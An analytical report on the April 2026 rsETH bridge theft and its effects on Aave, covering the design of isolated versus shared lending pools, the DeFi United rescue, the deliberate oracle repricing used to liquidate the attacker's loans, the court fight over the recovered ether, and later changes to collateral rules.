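With a separate, isolated market for rsETH, other WETH lenders would have lost nothing, instead of everyone losing 1.54%. Many of the people whose $1.16 billion of ether was lent against rsETH would probably not have lent it knowingly, or would have charged more interest. A smaller market would have left less for the attacker to borrow. This is a stronger argument for isolation than Morpho's result, but lenders in the isolated market could still have been unable to withdraw, because rsETH loopers had no good way to repay.

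In *Performance Guarantees for Permissionless Lending*, Wang and Yu (2026) propose replacing pools with fixed-term loans between individuals, partly to avoid this withdrawal problem. Lenders would know when a loan was due but would normally have to wait until then for their money.

### Aave V4's hubs and spokes

Aave's newest version, V4, combines shared and isolated lending. A hub holds the shared liquidity, and users deposit and borrow through spokes, each with its own collateral rules. A spoke can draw from the hub only up to a set limit. One participant in *rsETH incident* called this a middle ground between Morpho's markets and V3's large pools.

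For example, suppose a hub has 1,000 WETH and a spoke for rsETH may borrow at most 50 WETH of it. If the rsETH becomes worthless, depositors in the hub lose up to 5%, whereas they would lose nothing if the spoke were fully isolated. The protection depends on keeping the limit low. V3 also had deposit caps, but Aave had let the cap for rsETH on Core grow to about half a million tokens. Users could still empty a hub by withdrawing or borrowing all of its idle tokens, even if no spoke had made a loss.

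Aave V4 supported rsETH at the time of the theft. BeInCrypto's *Aave WETH Suppliers Urged to Withdraw After KelpDAO rsETH Exploit* quotes Aave as saying it had frozen the token on both versions. According to Galaxy Research, the Protocol Security Council disabled deposits and loans on V4's Ethereum Core Hub and on a spoke for Kelp.

In its incident report, Aave listed eight positions, all on V3, that together held all 89,567 rsETH the attacker deposited on Aave. The theft therefore did not test whether V4's limits work, although Russo wrote in *Kelp DAO Loses $293M in Bridge Exploit* that the attacker borrowed on both V3 and V4.

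### The cost of isolation

Isolation reduces how much lenders can lose from one bad collateral asset, but it also leaves money idle. *Bottlenecked* (Chitra, Schneider and Thogiti, 2026) compares the two costs. It considers both the money available for loans and a separate reserve, called junior capital, that absorbs losses before lenders do.

One of their examples has seven kinds of collateral. Borrowers using each kind may want up to 1 unit of ether, but all borrowers together never want more than 3. The reserve must be large enough to cover the failure of any one kind of collateral. The last column uses the same assumption as their historical tests, that a unit of reserve costs three times as much as a unit of money for lending.

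| Design | Lending money | Reserve | Total capital | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven isolated pools | 7 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Complete sharing | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Each collateral can use three of seven pools | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 8 |

Isolated pools need 7 units because any pool's borrowers may ask for a full unit, although at least 4 units are always idle. Complete sharing needs only 3, but someone with worthless collateral could take all of it. In the mixed design, each pool has half a unit, so a failed collateral can drain at most 1.5. Isolation is cheaper than complete sharing if reserve capital costs more than twice as much as lending money:

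*7 + price × 1 < 3 + price × 3, so price > 2*

Chitra and colleagues prove that the mixed approach's advantage grows as systems get larger, provided there is enough spare capacity. When the number of collateral types, the pools and the demand for loans all quadruple, the extra cost of protection roughly quadruples under either isolation or complete sharing, but only about doubles under the best mixed design.

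The advantage over isolation was much smaller when they applied the model to past Morpho data. For the Kelp case, they grouped 15 markets into five types of borrowers and redesigned the system for each of 22 days around the theft. The best design cost 20.1% to 34.5% less than complete sharing, but only 0.7% to 1.5% less than isolation. The paper's abstract reports savings of up to 34.5% over designs resembling Aave and Morpho, which is misleading for Morpho.

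Sharing saves lending money only if different borrowers need it at different times. With *Q* for the sum of each group's highest debt, *s* for the highest combined debt and *L* for the largest group's highest debt, the saving over isolation cannot exceed:

*(Q − s) ÷ (Q + 3L)*

If every group's debt peaks on the same day, *Q* equals *s* and the saving is zero. In the Resolv data, *s* was about 98% of *Q*, which limited the saving to about 0.6%.

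Isolation did worse when demand changed. Chitra and colleagues kept the Kelp designs from the day before the theft and tested them against borrowers' actual debts on each of the next 15 days. The isolated pools fell short of demand every day, by as much as 989 WETH, while the mixed and completely shared designs always met it. There was always enough lending capacity in total, but some of it was in the wrong pools. The test treated each day separately and did not include a run by depositors.

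The mixed design would also have made this theft larger, because a failure of the Kelp group could drain 37,743 WETH instead of 496. The smaller figure is worth about $1.1 million, close to the exposure Frambot reported. The increase was acceptable in the model because the reserve only had to cover the worst case, and another group could already drain 43,424 WETH. The best mixed design by this measure would therefore have let a thief with stolen rsETH take 76 times as much, and relied on the reserve to repay lenders.

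### How contained was the shock?

Glassnode concluded that the damage was contained, and prices mostly support this. It found that four other staking and restaking tokens (stETH, weETH, ezETH and pufETH) did not fall materially against ether. Other sources reported small discounts, including one of about 0.5% on weETH, compared with 19% on rsETH. Traders therefore seem to have treated the problem as specific to Kelp.

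The AAVE token fell by about a fifth in two days. Its holders had reason to fear having to help cover any bad debt. Traders betting against AAVE with perpetual futures, contracts with no expiry date, were willing to pay to keep those bets open.

US exchange-traded funds that hold ether continued to attract money after the theft. They took in a net $67.8 million on 20 April and $43.4 million on 21 April, compared with $127.4 million on the last trading day before the theft. BlackRock's two funds took in more than the net total on both days, so the other funds together had net outflows of about $21.5 million and then $9.1 million. These flows suggest that investors still wanted ether, but they are a poor measure of confidence in lending platforms, which fund investors do not need to use.

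The record one-day fall in WETH supply is harder to interpret because Glassnode attributes about 41% of it to Justin Sun's withdrawal and the attacker's loans. The supply grew by 38,750 WETH the next day, about a tenth of what it had lost. Many early withdrawals may have ended up as plain ether, as Glassnode argues, but SparkLend's growth shows that some money moved to another lender within days.

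Withdrawals from other platforms are the main evidence that the shock was not contained. Galaxy Research reports net outflows from Morpho, Sky (which issues the USDS stablecoin) and JupLend (a lender on the Solana blockchain), although their exposure to rsETH was minimal or zero. TVL across DeFi fell by $13.2 billion in 48 hours, from about $99.5 billion to $86.3 billion. Aave accounted for $8.45 billion of that drop, and TVL on all other platforms fell by about $4.7 billion, or 6%.

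Ether's price fell by just over 3% in the same period. Even if the other platforms had held nothing but ether, that drop would explain only about $2.4 billion of their decline. The remaining $2.3 billion is more than 50 times what the attacker borrowed from Compound and Euler.

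## How the shortfall was filled and the attacker's loans were closed

Kelp never had to impose either of the losses in Aave's scenarios, because a coalition of companies, foundations and individuals agreed to replace the missing backing. Aave's service providers had organised the coalition, called DeFi United, within six days of the theft. It had to put enough rsETH in the lockbox to back every copy on other networks, and close the attacker's loans without causing lenders a loss.

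### How much ether was missing

On 24 April, TokenLogic (2026), in *[ARFC] rsETH Incident Funding Update*, asked AAVE holders for 25,000 ether and set out what the coalition needed:

| | Ether |
|---|---|
| Backing for every copy on other networks | 163,183 |
| rsETH already in the lockbox | −43,168 |
| **Amount the lockbox still needed** | **120,015** |
| Ether frozen on Arbitrum | −30,766 |
| Expected surplus from the attacker's Aave loans | −12,323 |
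| Expected surplus from the attacker's Compound loans | −1,845 |
| **Gap for donations and longer loans** | **75,081** |

TokenLogic describes the first figure as the value of 152,577 rsETH taken from the lockbox. The attacker took only 116,500 rsETH, and 152,577 is the number of copies on other networks. TokenLogic also credits Kelp with recovering the tokens in the second row. Most of them had probably come from the attacker's transfer of stolen rsETH to Arbitrum.

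The proposal also gives the final gap as 75,228 ether. This figure is higher because TokenLogic put the total of the four deductions at 87,955 ether, though they add up to 88,102. The 147 ether discrepancy had no practical effect.

The coalition would deposit the ether with Kelp, receive newly minted rsETH and put those tokens in the lockbox as backing. At the normal rate, 120,015 ether buys about 112,200 rsETH, which matches the number of unbacked copies. Kelp's ether and rsETH supply would grow in proportion, so the exchange rate would stay the same for everyone else.

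The coalition needed all 120,015 ether to complete the repair, but about 45,000 of it depended on the Arbitrum ether and the attacker's loans, which could take weeks to produce funds. TokenLogic therefore planned short-term loans to cover the wait. It warned that the plan also relied on Kelp reopening withdrawals and LayerZero reopening the bridge, neither of which the coalition controlled.

### Donations, loans and promises

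By 24 April, Ether.fi, Lido, Ethena, BGD Labs and several others had pledged to donate 14,570 ether, and Mantle had offered to lend up to 30,000. With 25,000 from the Aave DAO, the total came to up to 69,570 ether, about 5,500 less than the shortfall.

The same day, *DeFi Protocols Raise $161mn in rsETH Rescue Effort* (Jaupi, 2026) reported pledges of more than 69,500 ether and described them as donations. That total is close to TokenLogic's, which includes Mantle's loan and money that AAVE holders had not yet approved. Donations from anyone other than the DAO made up only about a fifth of TokenLogic's total.

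Larger pledges followed over the next few days. The main ones were:

| Contributor | Ether | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Mantle | Up to 30,000 | Loan |
| Consensys, an Ethereum software company, and its founder Joe Lubin | 30,000 | Commitment, terms unclear |
| Aave DAO | 25,000 | Donation, subject to a vote |
| LayerZero | More than 10,000 | 5,000 as a donation, 5,000 as a deposit |
| Stani Kulechov, Aave's founder | 5,000 | Personal contribution |
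| Ether.fi Foundation | 5,000 | Donation |
| Lido | Up to 2,500 | Donation |

Unchained's *DeFi United Releases Technical Plan to Restore rsETH Backing* reported more than $300 million in disclosed pledges in late April. At the prices in Aave's incident report, that was worth about 130,000 ether, enough in theory to fill the lockbox.

But the total included money the coalition would have to return. The Defiant's *DeFi United Outlines Technical Path to Make Kelp's rsETH Whole* reports that LayerZero was donating only half of its headline amount. *Circle Ventures Acquires AAVE Tokens to Support DeFi Recovery Efforts* (Miller, 2026) describes how Circle Ventures joined the coalition by buying AAVE tokens, which may support the token's price but doesn't by itself put ether in the lockbox.

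An independent website, *rsETH Incident · April 18 Relief Tracker*, listed donations, repayable loans and recovered funds separately. It also distinguished contributions with a public transaction from those only announced. It left out more than 116,000 anonymous wallets that had sent money directly to the coalition.

Donations after the vote would go toward repaying Mantle and would not reduce the DAO's 25,000 ether contribution. TokenLogic said fixing the contribution would avoid delay while the total was still changing. Under Mantle's terms, the DAO could owe Mantle 30,000 ether on top of its contribution if no further donations arrived. The two amounts together were worth about $127 million, or 70% of the DAO's treasury.

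TokenLogic also sought permission for Aave Labs to sign loans on the DAO's behalf and pledge the DAO's assets and future revenue as security. The proposal mentioned warrants (rights to buy tokens at a set price) and possible token sales. TokenLogic promised to limit total borrowing, the share of revenue going to lenders, and the length of each loan. It gave no figures for the revenue share or the loan length, so AAVE holders had to judge the plan without knowing what the loans would cost.

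### Should the DAO have demanded reform first?

TokenLogic presented the donation as part of a long-standing commitment to users. In 2022, the DAO paid off about $1.9 million of bad debt that a trader's failed bet on the CRV token had left on Aave, and the new request was about 30 times as large.

In a reply to TokenLogic, Robby Greenfield supported the rescue but wanted the DAO to adopt binding collateral rules before releasing any money. He pointed out that the DAO had covered the 2022 loss without changing how it assessed risk, and he expected the next loss to be larger if it did so again.

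Another user replied that there might not be enough time to write new rules before the rescue, and suggested working on both at once. Greenfield agreed, provided the vote included deadlines and a budget for the new rules. A later reply argued that the rescue should come first, just as a father whose son ignores his warnings and falls into a river should pull him out before teaching him. A delay would have hurt WETH depositors on L2s, who still could not withdraw and mostly had no part in choosing the collateral.

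Greenfield's original concern was still reasonable, because voters lose their leverage once the money is paid out. Another commenter suggested a better way to keep that leverage by funding the rescue immediately but cutting the borrowing limits for rsETH and similar tokens before their markets returned to normal. This would have pressured the DAO and issuers like Kelp without making trapped depositors wait.

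Others objected to the DAO paying at all. The failure had begun at Kelp and LayerZero, and some AAVE holders feared that hackers and careless issuers would now expect Aave to cover every loss. Several commenters also said that Aave users on Harmony had never got their money back after the earlier hack of its bridge, which weakens TokenLogic's claim of a long-standing commitment.

Goverland (2026), a DAO vote tracker, lists the proposal as going to a vote. Neither the title nor the summary of the recoveries in that listing includes Greenfield's preconditions. The law firm Travers Smith counted the DAO among the fund's main contributors by 30 April (*DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*).

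### Lowering the price of rsETH on purpose

Filling the lockbox would not have closed the attacker's loans. They could not be liquidated at Aave's quoted price, and nobody expected the attacker to repay them. Restoring rsETH to full value would also have made the attacker's collateral worth about 12,000 ether more than the debt. Someone had to take the collateral before that surplus could help pay for the rescue.

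The coalition's plan, described in The Block's *DeFi United unveils plan to restore rsETH* (2026), was to make Aave's oracle report a false low price for a short time:

1. AAVE holders vote to change the rsETH price.
2. The lower price makes the attacker's eight loans eligible for liquidation and leaves them with more debt than collateral.
3. A liquidator takes the rsETH, and Aave records the unpaid debt as a deficit.
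4. The rsETH goes to the Recovery Guardian, a coalition wallet that needs several people's approval for each transfer.
5. Aave restores the normal oracle price.
6. The coalition redeems the rsETH for ether through Kelp and uses it to repay the deficit.

A fall of about 3% would have made most of the loans eligible, but the liquidator would then have needed enough WETH to repay nearly all of the debt. A much lower price reduces the amount needed at the start. Suppose the oracle had valued rsETH at 0.10 ether, an invented figure, when the coalition liquidated the attacker's largest loan:

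| | Ether |
|---|---|
| Attacker's debt | 52,460 |
| Quoted value of 53,000 rsETH | 5,300 |
| Payment by the liquidator, with a 1% bonus | 5,248 |
| Deficit on Aave | 47,212 |
| Later redemption at 1.07 ether per rsETH | 56,710 |
| Left after repaying the deficit and the liquidator's payment | 4,250 |

The surplus is 56,710 − 52,460 = 4,250, the same as it would be at the normal price. But the coalition needs 5,248 ether at first instead of more than 52,000. WETH depositors carry the rest as a deficit until Kelp pays out.

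At the false price, anyone who liquidated this loan before the coalition did could have bought rsETH worth 56,710 ether for 5,248 ether. Honest borrowers such as the EarnETH vault could also have lost their collateral, because the oracle price applies to everyone who pledges rsETH in a market.

The plan therefore covered only the eight positions and required Aave to restore the oracle afterwards. The safest method is to lower the price, liquidate those positions and restore the price in a single transaction, so nobody else can act in between. The plan also had to stop the deliberate deficit from triggering automatic slashing of Umbrella stakers, and Aave said its proposal would do so.

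The attacker could also see the plan, and the coalition warned that interference might prevent Aave from recording the full deficit and require more liquidations. For example, debt counts as bad debt only when the borrower has no collateral left, so a small deposit of another token could have delayed the process.

The first binding vote was cancelled and replaced, while forum users complained about the delay. On 6 May, 18 days after the theft, Aave liquidated the attacker's loans on Ethereum and Arbitrum. *Aave Liquidates Kelp Hacker Positions as Arbitrum Vote Clears Path* reported that no other users were affected.

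### What a vote can do to a borrower's collateral

The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions* (2026) states that AAVE holders voted to manipulate the oracle. The May vote showed that AAVE holders can make a loan eligible for liquidation by choosing a different price, even when the borrower is within the published limits. Borrowers on Aave usually think of liquidation as a result of market prices and fixed limits.

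In this case, the borrower had pledged stolen tokens, and the plan aimed to protect everyone else. But the contracts apply the same rules to thieves and honest borrowers. The public vote and the waiting period before it takes effect protect honest borrowers by giving them time to object or repay. That protection would be weak for someone with a large loan that is hard to unwind, as most rsETH loopers found theirs to be in April.

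The delay also makes this a poor emergency tool. It worked because the attacker's collateral stayed in place for 18 days. The vote could not have stopped the original loans, which the attacker took out in less than an hour.

### Why the Compound figure grew ninefold

On 24 April, TokenLogic expected 1,845 ether from the attacker's Compound loans. Four days later, the coalition's plan put the amount at 16,776. The price of ether had not changed nearly enough to explain the difference. The first figure is probably the surplus after repaying Compound's lenders, and the second is probably the loan itself.

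According to The Defiant, the attacker had about 107,000 rsETH on Aave and Compound combined. Subtracting the 89,567 on Aave leaves about 17,400 on Compound, and at 1.07 ether each, the numbers fit closely:

| In ether | Aave | Compound |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's collateral at normal value | 95,840 | 18,620 |
| Attacker's debt | 83,660 | 16,780 |
| Surplus | 12,180 | 1,840 |

A loan of 16,776 ether was also worth about $39 million in April, which matches PeckShield's estimate of what the attacker borrowed from Compound.

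For Aave, The Block gives an expected recovery of roughly 13,000 ether, which is close to the surplus. Adding this to the 16,776 ether from Compound would be a mistake, because Compound's lenders were owed nearly all of that ether and only about 1,800 could go toward the lockbox.

### How Arbitrum took the ether without the attacker's key

On 21 April, Arbitrum's Security Council moved 30,766 ether from one of the attacker's addresses without its private key, the secret code normally needed to authorise transactions from an address.

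The council can change Arbitrum's software if nine of its twelve members approve. Travers Smith explains that the council added a temporary function to the Ethereum contract that sends messages to Arbitrum. The function let the council send a transaction that appeared to come from the attacker. The council used it to transfer the ether to an address controlled by Arbitrum's token holders, then removed the function in the same Ethereum transaction. Arbitrum kept running throughout.

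A council member said the group had spent countless hours debating the technical, practical, ethical and political questions and had received input from law enforcement. Many users were probably surprised that the council could move assets from an ordinary address. The same power could be used against someone investigators had wrongly linked to a theft.

The action by Arbitrum's council had precedents. After a large theft in 2016, most of the Ethereum community accepted a change to the blockchain's records that returned the money. In 2023, the High Court in England ordered the company behind Oasis, a DeFi application, to use a flaw in its contracts to recover stolen assets. Arbitrum's council acted without a court order, using a power already built into the network.

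Aave Labs, Kelp, LayerZero, Ether.fi and Compound asked Arbitrum's token holders to release the ether for the rescue. Travers Smith warned in its account, current to 30 April, that interventions like this could lead to competing claims from innocent parties, and one such claim arrived on 1 May.

### Victims of North Korea claim the ether

On 1 May, the law firm Gerstein Harrow served a restraining notice on Arbitrum DAO, barring it from moving the ether. In a post on Arbitrum's forum, Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, said a federal court in New York had authorised him to serve the notice and three writs of execution, which are orders for collecting a debt from someone's property.

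His clients are families with unpaid court judgments against North Korea for terrorism. They include Han Kim and Yong Seok Kim, who won more than $300 million in 2015 after the North Korean government killed their relative. Unchained, a crypto news outlet, puts the total at more than $877 million before interest, while Law360's *Kim et al v. The Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025) gives $696 million. Both amounts far exceed the roughly $71 million of frozen ether.

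The families argue that North Korean hackers stole the assets, so the ether belongs to North Korea and its creditors can take it. LayerZero had publicly blamed North Korea within two days of the theft, which gave the families, another group of victims, a reason to claim the recovered money.

Aave LLC, a company linked to the platform, filed an emergency motion on 4 May. Its main argument was that "a thief does not own what he steals", according to The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze* (2026). Aave also said nobody had proved North Korea's involvement. If the court kept the notice in place, Aave wanted the families to post a cash bond of at least $300 million to cover possible damage, according to The Defiant's *Aave Asks Court to Vacate Restraining Notice Targeting Recovered Kelp DAO Assets*.

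Aave's main argument applies more easily to the rsETH than to the ether. The attacker stole the rsETH from the lockbox, then used it as collateral to borrow ether from lenders under Aave's normal rules. The borrowing looks more like fraud than theft. This can matter because someone who obtains property by fraud may acquire a limited legal interest in it, while a thief generally acquires none.

Judge Margaret Garnett allowed the transfer on 8 May without deciding who owned the ether. The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* calls the ruling procedural. Arbitrum's token holders could vote to send the ether to a wallet controlled by Aave LLC, but the legal restrictions would still apply, so Aave could not spend it on the rescue.

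OneKey's *NY Judge Postpones Hearing on Aave's Bid to Unlock $71M* (2026) describes a second order, dated 13 May. Aave had argued that keeping the ether locked could set off liquidations and compound users' losses. Garnett accepted that users might suffer harm soon, but found that Aave had not shown the compounding losses were actual and imminent. She asked both sides to answer six legal questions and scheduled another hearing for 5 June.

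The questions covered the difference between fraud and theft, which law decides the order in which creditors get paid, and whether the court should treat the ether as held in trust for the victims. Garnett also asked whether Aave or Arbitrum could identify those victims and pay each a proportionate share. Doing this would be difficult, because depositors had moved in and out of Aave's pools since the theft, and the coalition was already replacing much of what they might have lost.

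As of mid-May, the court had not decided who owned the ether. If the families won all of it, the coalition's gap would grow from 75,081 to 105,847 ether, and whoever had agreed to repay the short-term loans would have to find the money elsewhere.

### Refilling the lockbox

Without waiting for the case to end, the coalition converted ether into rsETH and deposited it in the lockbox in stages, in case the repaired bridge still had a weakness. LayerZero and Kelp had added security measures, but these had not yet faced an attack. A failure after the first deposit would have endangered fewer tokens than if the coalition had deposited all of the roughly 112,200 rsETH at once, although this protection shrank as the lockbox filled. One AAVE holder had earlier worried that the hackers might wait for DeFi United to fill the lockbox and then rob it again.

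Aave had reopened WETH borrowing on the L2s by mid-May, before the last of the rsETH arrived. According to Protos' *Aave TVL still down 43% since KelpDAO hack*, the deposits continued through late May, when Aave declared all its markets back to normal. *Aave Plans Sweeping Risk Overhaul After Kelp Hack* (2026) reports that the emergency lasted nearly six weeks.

### What the DAO and depositors paid

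The 25,000 ether sought from the DAO was worth about $57.5 million, nearly as much as all the ether and related tokens in its treasury on 20 April and about 13 months of its net income at the early 2026 rate. The final cost could be higher or lower, depending on how much of the loans was repaid by later donations and who received the Arbitrum ether.

The DAO might instead have spent a similar amount covering only Aave's bad debt and let rsETH holders share the loss. Aave's revised estimate for that scenario was $62.4 million, assuming the Arbitrum ether would go toward the repair. Without that ether, the estimate was $123.7 million. Joining the coalition was probably the better use of the money, since other contributors paid part of the cost and rsETH holders also avoided a loss.

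Protos writes that the attack left Aave with a nine-figure loss and gives an estimate of $246 million in bad debt for Aave and Compound combined. These figures describe potential losses that the rescue averted, not depositors' final losses. *Aave Plans Sweeping Risk Overhaul After Kelp Hack* also says that bad debt triggered the liquidity shortage, but depositors emptied the pools weeks before Aave recorded any deficit from the attacker's loans. The deficit in May was deliberate, and the coalition planned to repay it with the redeemed rsETH.

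WETH depositors who waited did not have to give up any of their deposits to cover the attacker's loans, but they lost the use of their money for weeks. A depositor on Base complained to Aave that their other positions were becoming risky and that they were missing opportunities, although they had never held rsETH.

People who sold their deposit receipts at a discount in April took a permanent loss, which was largest on the L2s. The rescue restored the receipts' value, but the gain went to the buyers.

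## What changed in deposits and collateral rules after the repair

Most of the money that left Aave in April had not returned by November. According to an EconoTimes headline, Aave's total value locked (TVL) was $16.36 billion around 10 November 2026, 38% below its level before the theft. Loopers returned much sooner than other users. AAVE holders had not yet voted on the largest proposed change to the collateral rules, which would close Aave's main market to rsETH and several similar tokens.

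### Deposits after April

| Date in 2026 | Aave's TVL |
|---|---|
| Just before the theft | $26.4 billion |
| 20 April | $17.95 billion |
| 22 April | About $16.4 billion |
| Late May | $13.9 billion to $15.1 billion, depending on the count |
| June, V3 only | $11.85 billion |
| About 10 November | $16.36 billion |

The June figure, from Bundi's *Pricing the DeFi Tail* (2026), leaves out Aave's other versions, so the recovery since then may be smaller than the table suggests. V4's outstanding loans passed $600 million in November, still only about 5% of Aave's total.

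Falling prices explain less than a third of the decline since April. Ether cost about $2,340 on the day of the theft and $2,072 on 11 November, a drop of 11.5%. If Aave had held only ether, that would have reduced its TVL by about $3 billion, out of a total fall of $10 billion. Users therefore removed roughly $7 billion more than they brought in. (This treats bitcoin tokens as if they had lost as much as ether.)

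Measured in tokens to exclude price changes, deposits in Core's WETH reserve were 2.58 million WETH on 20 April, nearly all of it on loan. By 8 May, deposits had fallen to about 2.02 million WETH and loans to 1.85 million, according to Cointelegraph's *Mantle Tokenholders Back Aave Credit Facility After rsETH Exploit*. The article also cites Galaxy Research's finding that utilisation stayed above 99% for 12.7 days, because deposits shrank along with the loans.

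SparkLend kept the deposits it had gained. Its TVL was $3.3 billion on 22 April and $3.41 billion in June, by Bundi's count. SparkLend had about $7 for every $100 in Aave before the theft and $29 in June. Aave lost billions more after 22 April, but SparkLend grew by only about $0.1 billion, so most of the later withdrawals must have gone elsewhere.

### Looping returns

Looping became profitable again once WETH utilisation fell below its optimum. On 8 May, with the emergency interest settings still in force, borrowers on Core paid about 1.95% a year:

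*2% × (91.6 ÷ 94) ≈ 1.95%*

That was below the yields of 2.40% for wstETH and 2.64% for weETH that TokenLogic had given in April. The return to the old settings on 18 May made little difference to loopers. At 80.6% utilisation, the level reached on 1 July, those settings give a borrowing rate of about 2.1%. With April's yield, a weETH looper at ten times leverage would have earned almost 8% a year.

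LlamaRisk's recommended deposit caps for Core show the change in demand:

| | wstETH | weETH |
|---|---|---|
| Before 18 May | 850,000 | 1,110,000 |
| LlamaRisk, 18 May | 810,000 | 1,075,000 |
| LlamaRisk, 14 August | 1,100,000 | 1,350,000 |

In May, LlamaRisk also recommended cutting the cap for ezETH, a smaller restaking token, from 20,000 to 6,690. Lower caps leave a thief less room to deposit stolen tokens. The summer increases expanded that room again for weETH and wstETH.

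By 22 July, the 20 largest weETH depositors on Core all had loans, and 16 were borrowing WETH, according to LlamaRisk. Their median health factor was 1.04. Most of the attacker's loans had started at 1.03, so these users had nearly as little margin. Deposits then grew from 1.04 million weETH to 1.17 million by mid-August. On Base, LlamaRisk recommended in June a cap of 39,900 for cbETH, Coinbase's staked-ether token, up from 5,000 in mid-May. Most of the largest cbETH depositors were borrowing WETH.

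Aave also considered looser limits for bitcoin tokens. *Narrowing price cushions leave Bitcoin loans vulnerable to 4.7% price dips* (Wright, 2026) describes a September proposal to raise the loan-to-value limit for WBTC and cbBTC from 73% to 81%, with a liquidation threshold of 85%. A maximum loan would have been exposed to liquidation after a 4.7% fall in price, rather than 6.4%. Supporters could argue that liquidators had closed such loans quickly in the past. These tokens are much easier to sell than rsETH, but the proposal did not address the weaknesses that the April hack had exposed.

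### Would the proposed limits have stopped the attacker?

Forum users proposed several ways to prevent a repeat. The table shows estimates of how much ether the attacker could have borrowed on Core under different rules. The 5,000-token limits are made up for illustration.

| Rule | Possible borrowing on Core |
|---|---|
| Limits in force in April | 52,854 ether (actual) |
| Loan-to-value limit of 68% | About 38,900 ether |
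| Room for only 5,000 more rsETH under the deposit cap | About 5,000 ether |
| No more than 5,000 WETH of new loans per hour | About 10,000 ether before the freeze |
| No new rsETH accepted | None |

The 68% limit comes from Greenfield (2026), in *[TEMP CHECK] Post-rsETH Collateral Framework*. Greenfield had also argued for binding rules before the DAO paid for the rescue. The proposal would give each collateral token 0 to 2 points on each of seven risks: redemption delays, layers of wrapping, bridges, regulation, oracle, price swings and liquidity. A total of 7 to 9 would limit E-Mode loans to 68% of the collateral, and 10 or more would rule the token out.

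By Greenfield's scoring, rsETH on Ethereum has 9 points and the copies on L2s have 12. The attacker could therefore still have borrowed on Core, but not on Arbitrum. The framework would have done more to limit the loss. With a 1% liquidation bonus, a loan at 68% creates bad debt only if the collateral loses more than about 31% of its value:

*1 − (0.68 × 1.01) ≈ 31%*

Loans within this limit would have left no bad debt under the 15.12% shared loss that Aave modelled in April, provided liquidators could sell the rsETH near its remaining value. Excluding the L2 copies would have protected WETH depositors on Mantle. As a first step, Greenfield proposed reducing the E-Mode limit from 93% to 83% for weETH and 80% for ezETH. These lower limits would also have covered a 15.12% loss.

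Greenfield expected these first cuts to cost Aave $7 million to $15 million a year, compared with total revenue of $145 million in 2025. The expected annual cost is far less than either April estimate of bad debt, but a loss that large is unlikely in any given year.

The scoring counts bridges without checking how well they are secured, so a bridge with one verifier gets the same score as one with five. On Ethereum, rsETH gets no points for bridge risk, although a theft from the lockbox could have cost its holders 15%. Greenfield also had to add an eighth risk, the time left until maturity, when a forum user asked about Pendle's tokens, which expire.

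Coin Insider's *aave tightens listing standards after rseth exploit* presents tiered limits, automatic downgrades and stricter reviews of what staked tokens depend on as ideas under discussion, despite its headline. BGD Labs had already noted the bridge's single verifier, to no effect, so a review of bridge dependence could have stopped the attack only if reviewers had the power to block a listing.

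In *[Discussion] Post-rsETH Post-Mortem*, a user argued that Aave had relied too much on market data, which had looked adequate for rsETH until the attack. The criticism is fair for bridge risk, which market data do not reveal. But the same data had shown that the rsETH market was far too thin for such a large deposit cap.

### Limits on how fast users can deposit and borrow

A user who replied to LlamaRisk in late April wanted Aave to leave little room for sudden deposits. The user said attackers could exploit large, one-off cap increases, and thought Aave could tighten the system without changing its core contracts. The latest increase on Core had probably made room for most of the attacker's rsETH, so this limit might have been the most effective of those proposed. But the attacker could still have used any remaining room in Aave's other markets.

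Later cap increases did not follow this advice. The August recommendation for weETH left room for about 185,000 more tokens, over three times the number of rsETH the attacker had deposited on Core.

The time-based borrowing limits that other users had suggested would also have slowed the exit loans in stablecoins, but not ordinary withdrawals. A few large borrowers could still have used up the whole allowance.

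A theft from the Binance exchange in October 2026 showed that Aave still had no borrowing limit strict enough to stop a large, sudden loan. iProUP's *Golpe a Binance* reports that the attacker's wallet deposited 60 million USDT on Aave and borrowed 19,762 WETH within three minutes. The Guardian froze the reserves 46 minutes later, too late to prevent the loan but faster than in April, when the first freeze came 77 minutes after the theft.

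This loan was less dangerous for depositors than the rsETH loans. It was about $44.6 million, or 74% of the collateral's value, and LlamaRisk considered the collateral sufficient. Aave still froze 175 reserves on V3 and 117 on V4, according to 品傳媒's *幣安駭案波及DeFi Aave解凍V3、V4市場 USDT等9資產暫停作抵押* (2026). It reopened them within a day but kept the loan-to-value limit at zero for nine tokens, including USDT and USDC.

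As in April, withdrawals continued while the freeze blocked new deposits, and several of the main stablecoin pools were soon almost fully lent out. LlamaRisk suggested temporarily cutting interest rates, as the Risk Steward had done for WETH after the theft.

Another proposal, in September, would let the Guardian freeze pools during an attack without immediately publishing its reasons, which could keep useful details from attackers, according to Bitcoinist's *Aave Governance Weighs Emergency Freeze Powers For Active Exploits*. It would not have limited the borrowing in April, because the Guardian could already freeze rsETH but acted too late. LlamaRisk's plans for V4, published on Goverland, include "freeze agents", or circuit breakers for individual spokes. These might act faster than people if they had a reliable warning signal.

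### The November plan to close Core to rsETH

LlamaRisk had already begun to remove little-used tokens. Its July proposal, *[ARFC] Low Adoption Asset Deprecation on Aave V3* (2026), included FBTC, a bitcoin token with $11.1 million of deposits on Core and only $63,000 on loan. Removing these tokens simplified the market but did little to reduce the danger from April, which had come from one of Aave's most popular kinds of collateral.

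On 10 November, LlamaRisk proposed limiting Core to established tokens that are easy to sell. Basis Desk's *Aave V3 Core Proposes Freezing $1.33B in Long-Tail Collateral* (2026) explains that the plan would freeze reserves holding $1.33 billion of collateral, which backs $1.03 billion of loans. Existing loans would stay open, as they did in the April freezes.

EconoTimes' *LlamaRisk Proposes Aave Freezes Affecting $538.6 Million in Collateral* (2026) gives a much smaller total because it counts only the three main tokens that Aave had not yet frozen. These were osETH from StakeWise, LBTC from Lombard and rETH from Rocket Pool. Aave had already frozen rsETH and tBTC, which account for most of the difference. The amounts marked "about" are calculated from the published totals:

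| Token | Collateral | Debt | Status before the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| rsETH | About $650 million | About $605 million | Frozen |
| osETH | $279.4 million | $256.6 million | Open |
| LBTC | About $177 million | About $72 million | Open |
| tBTC | About $137 million | About $53 million | Frozen |
| rETH | $81.8 million | $35.4 million | Open |
| Six smaller reserves | Small | About $8 million | Mostly inactive or little used |

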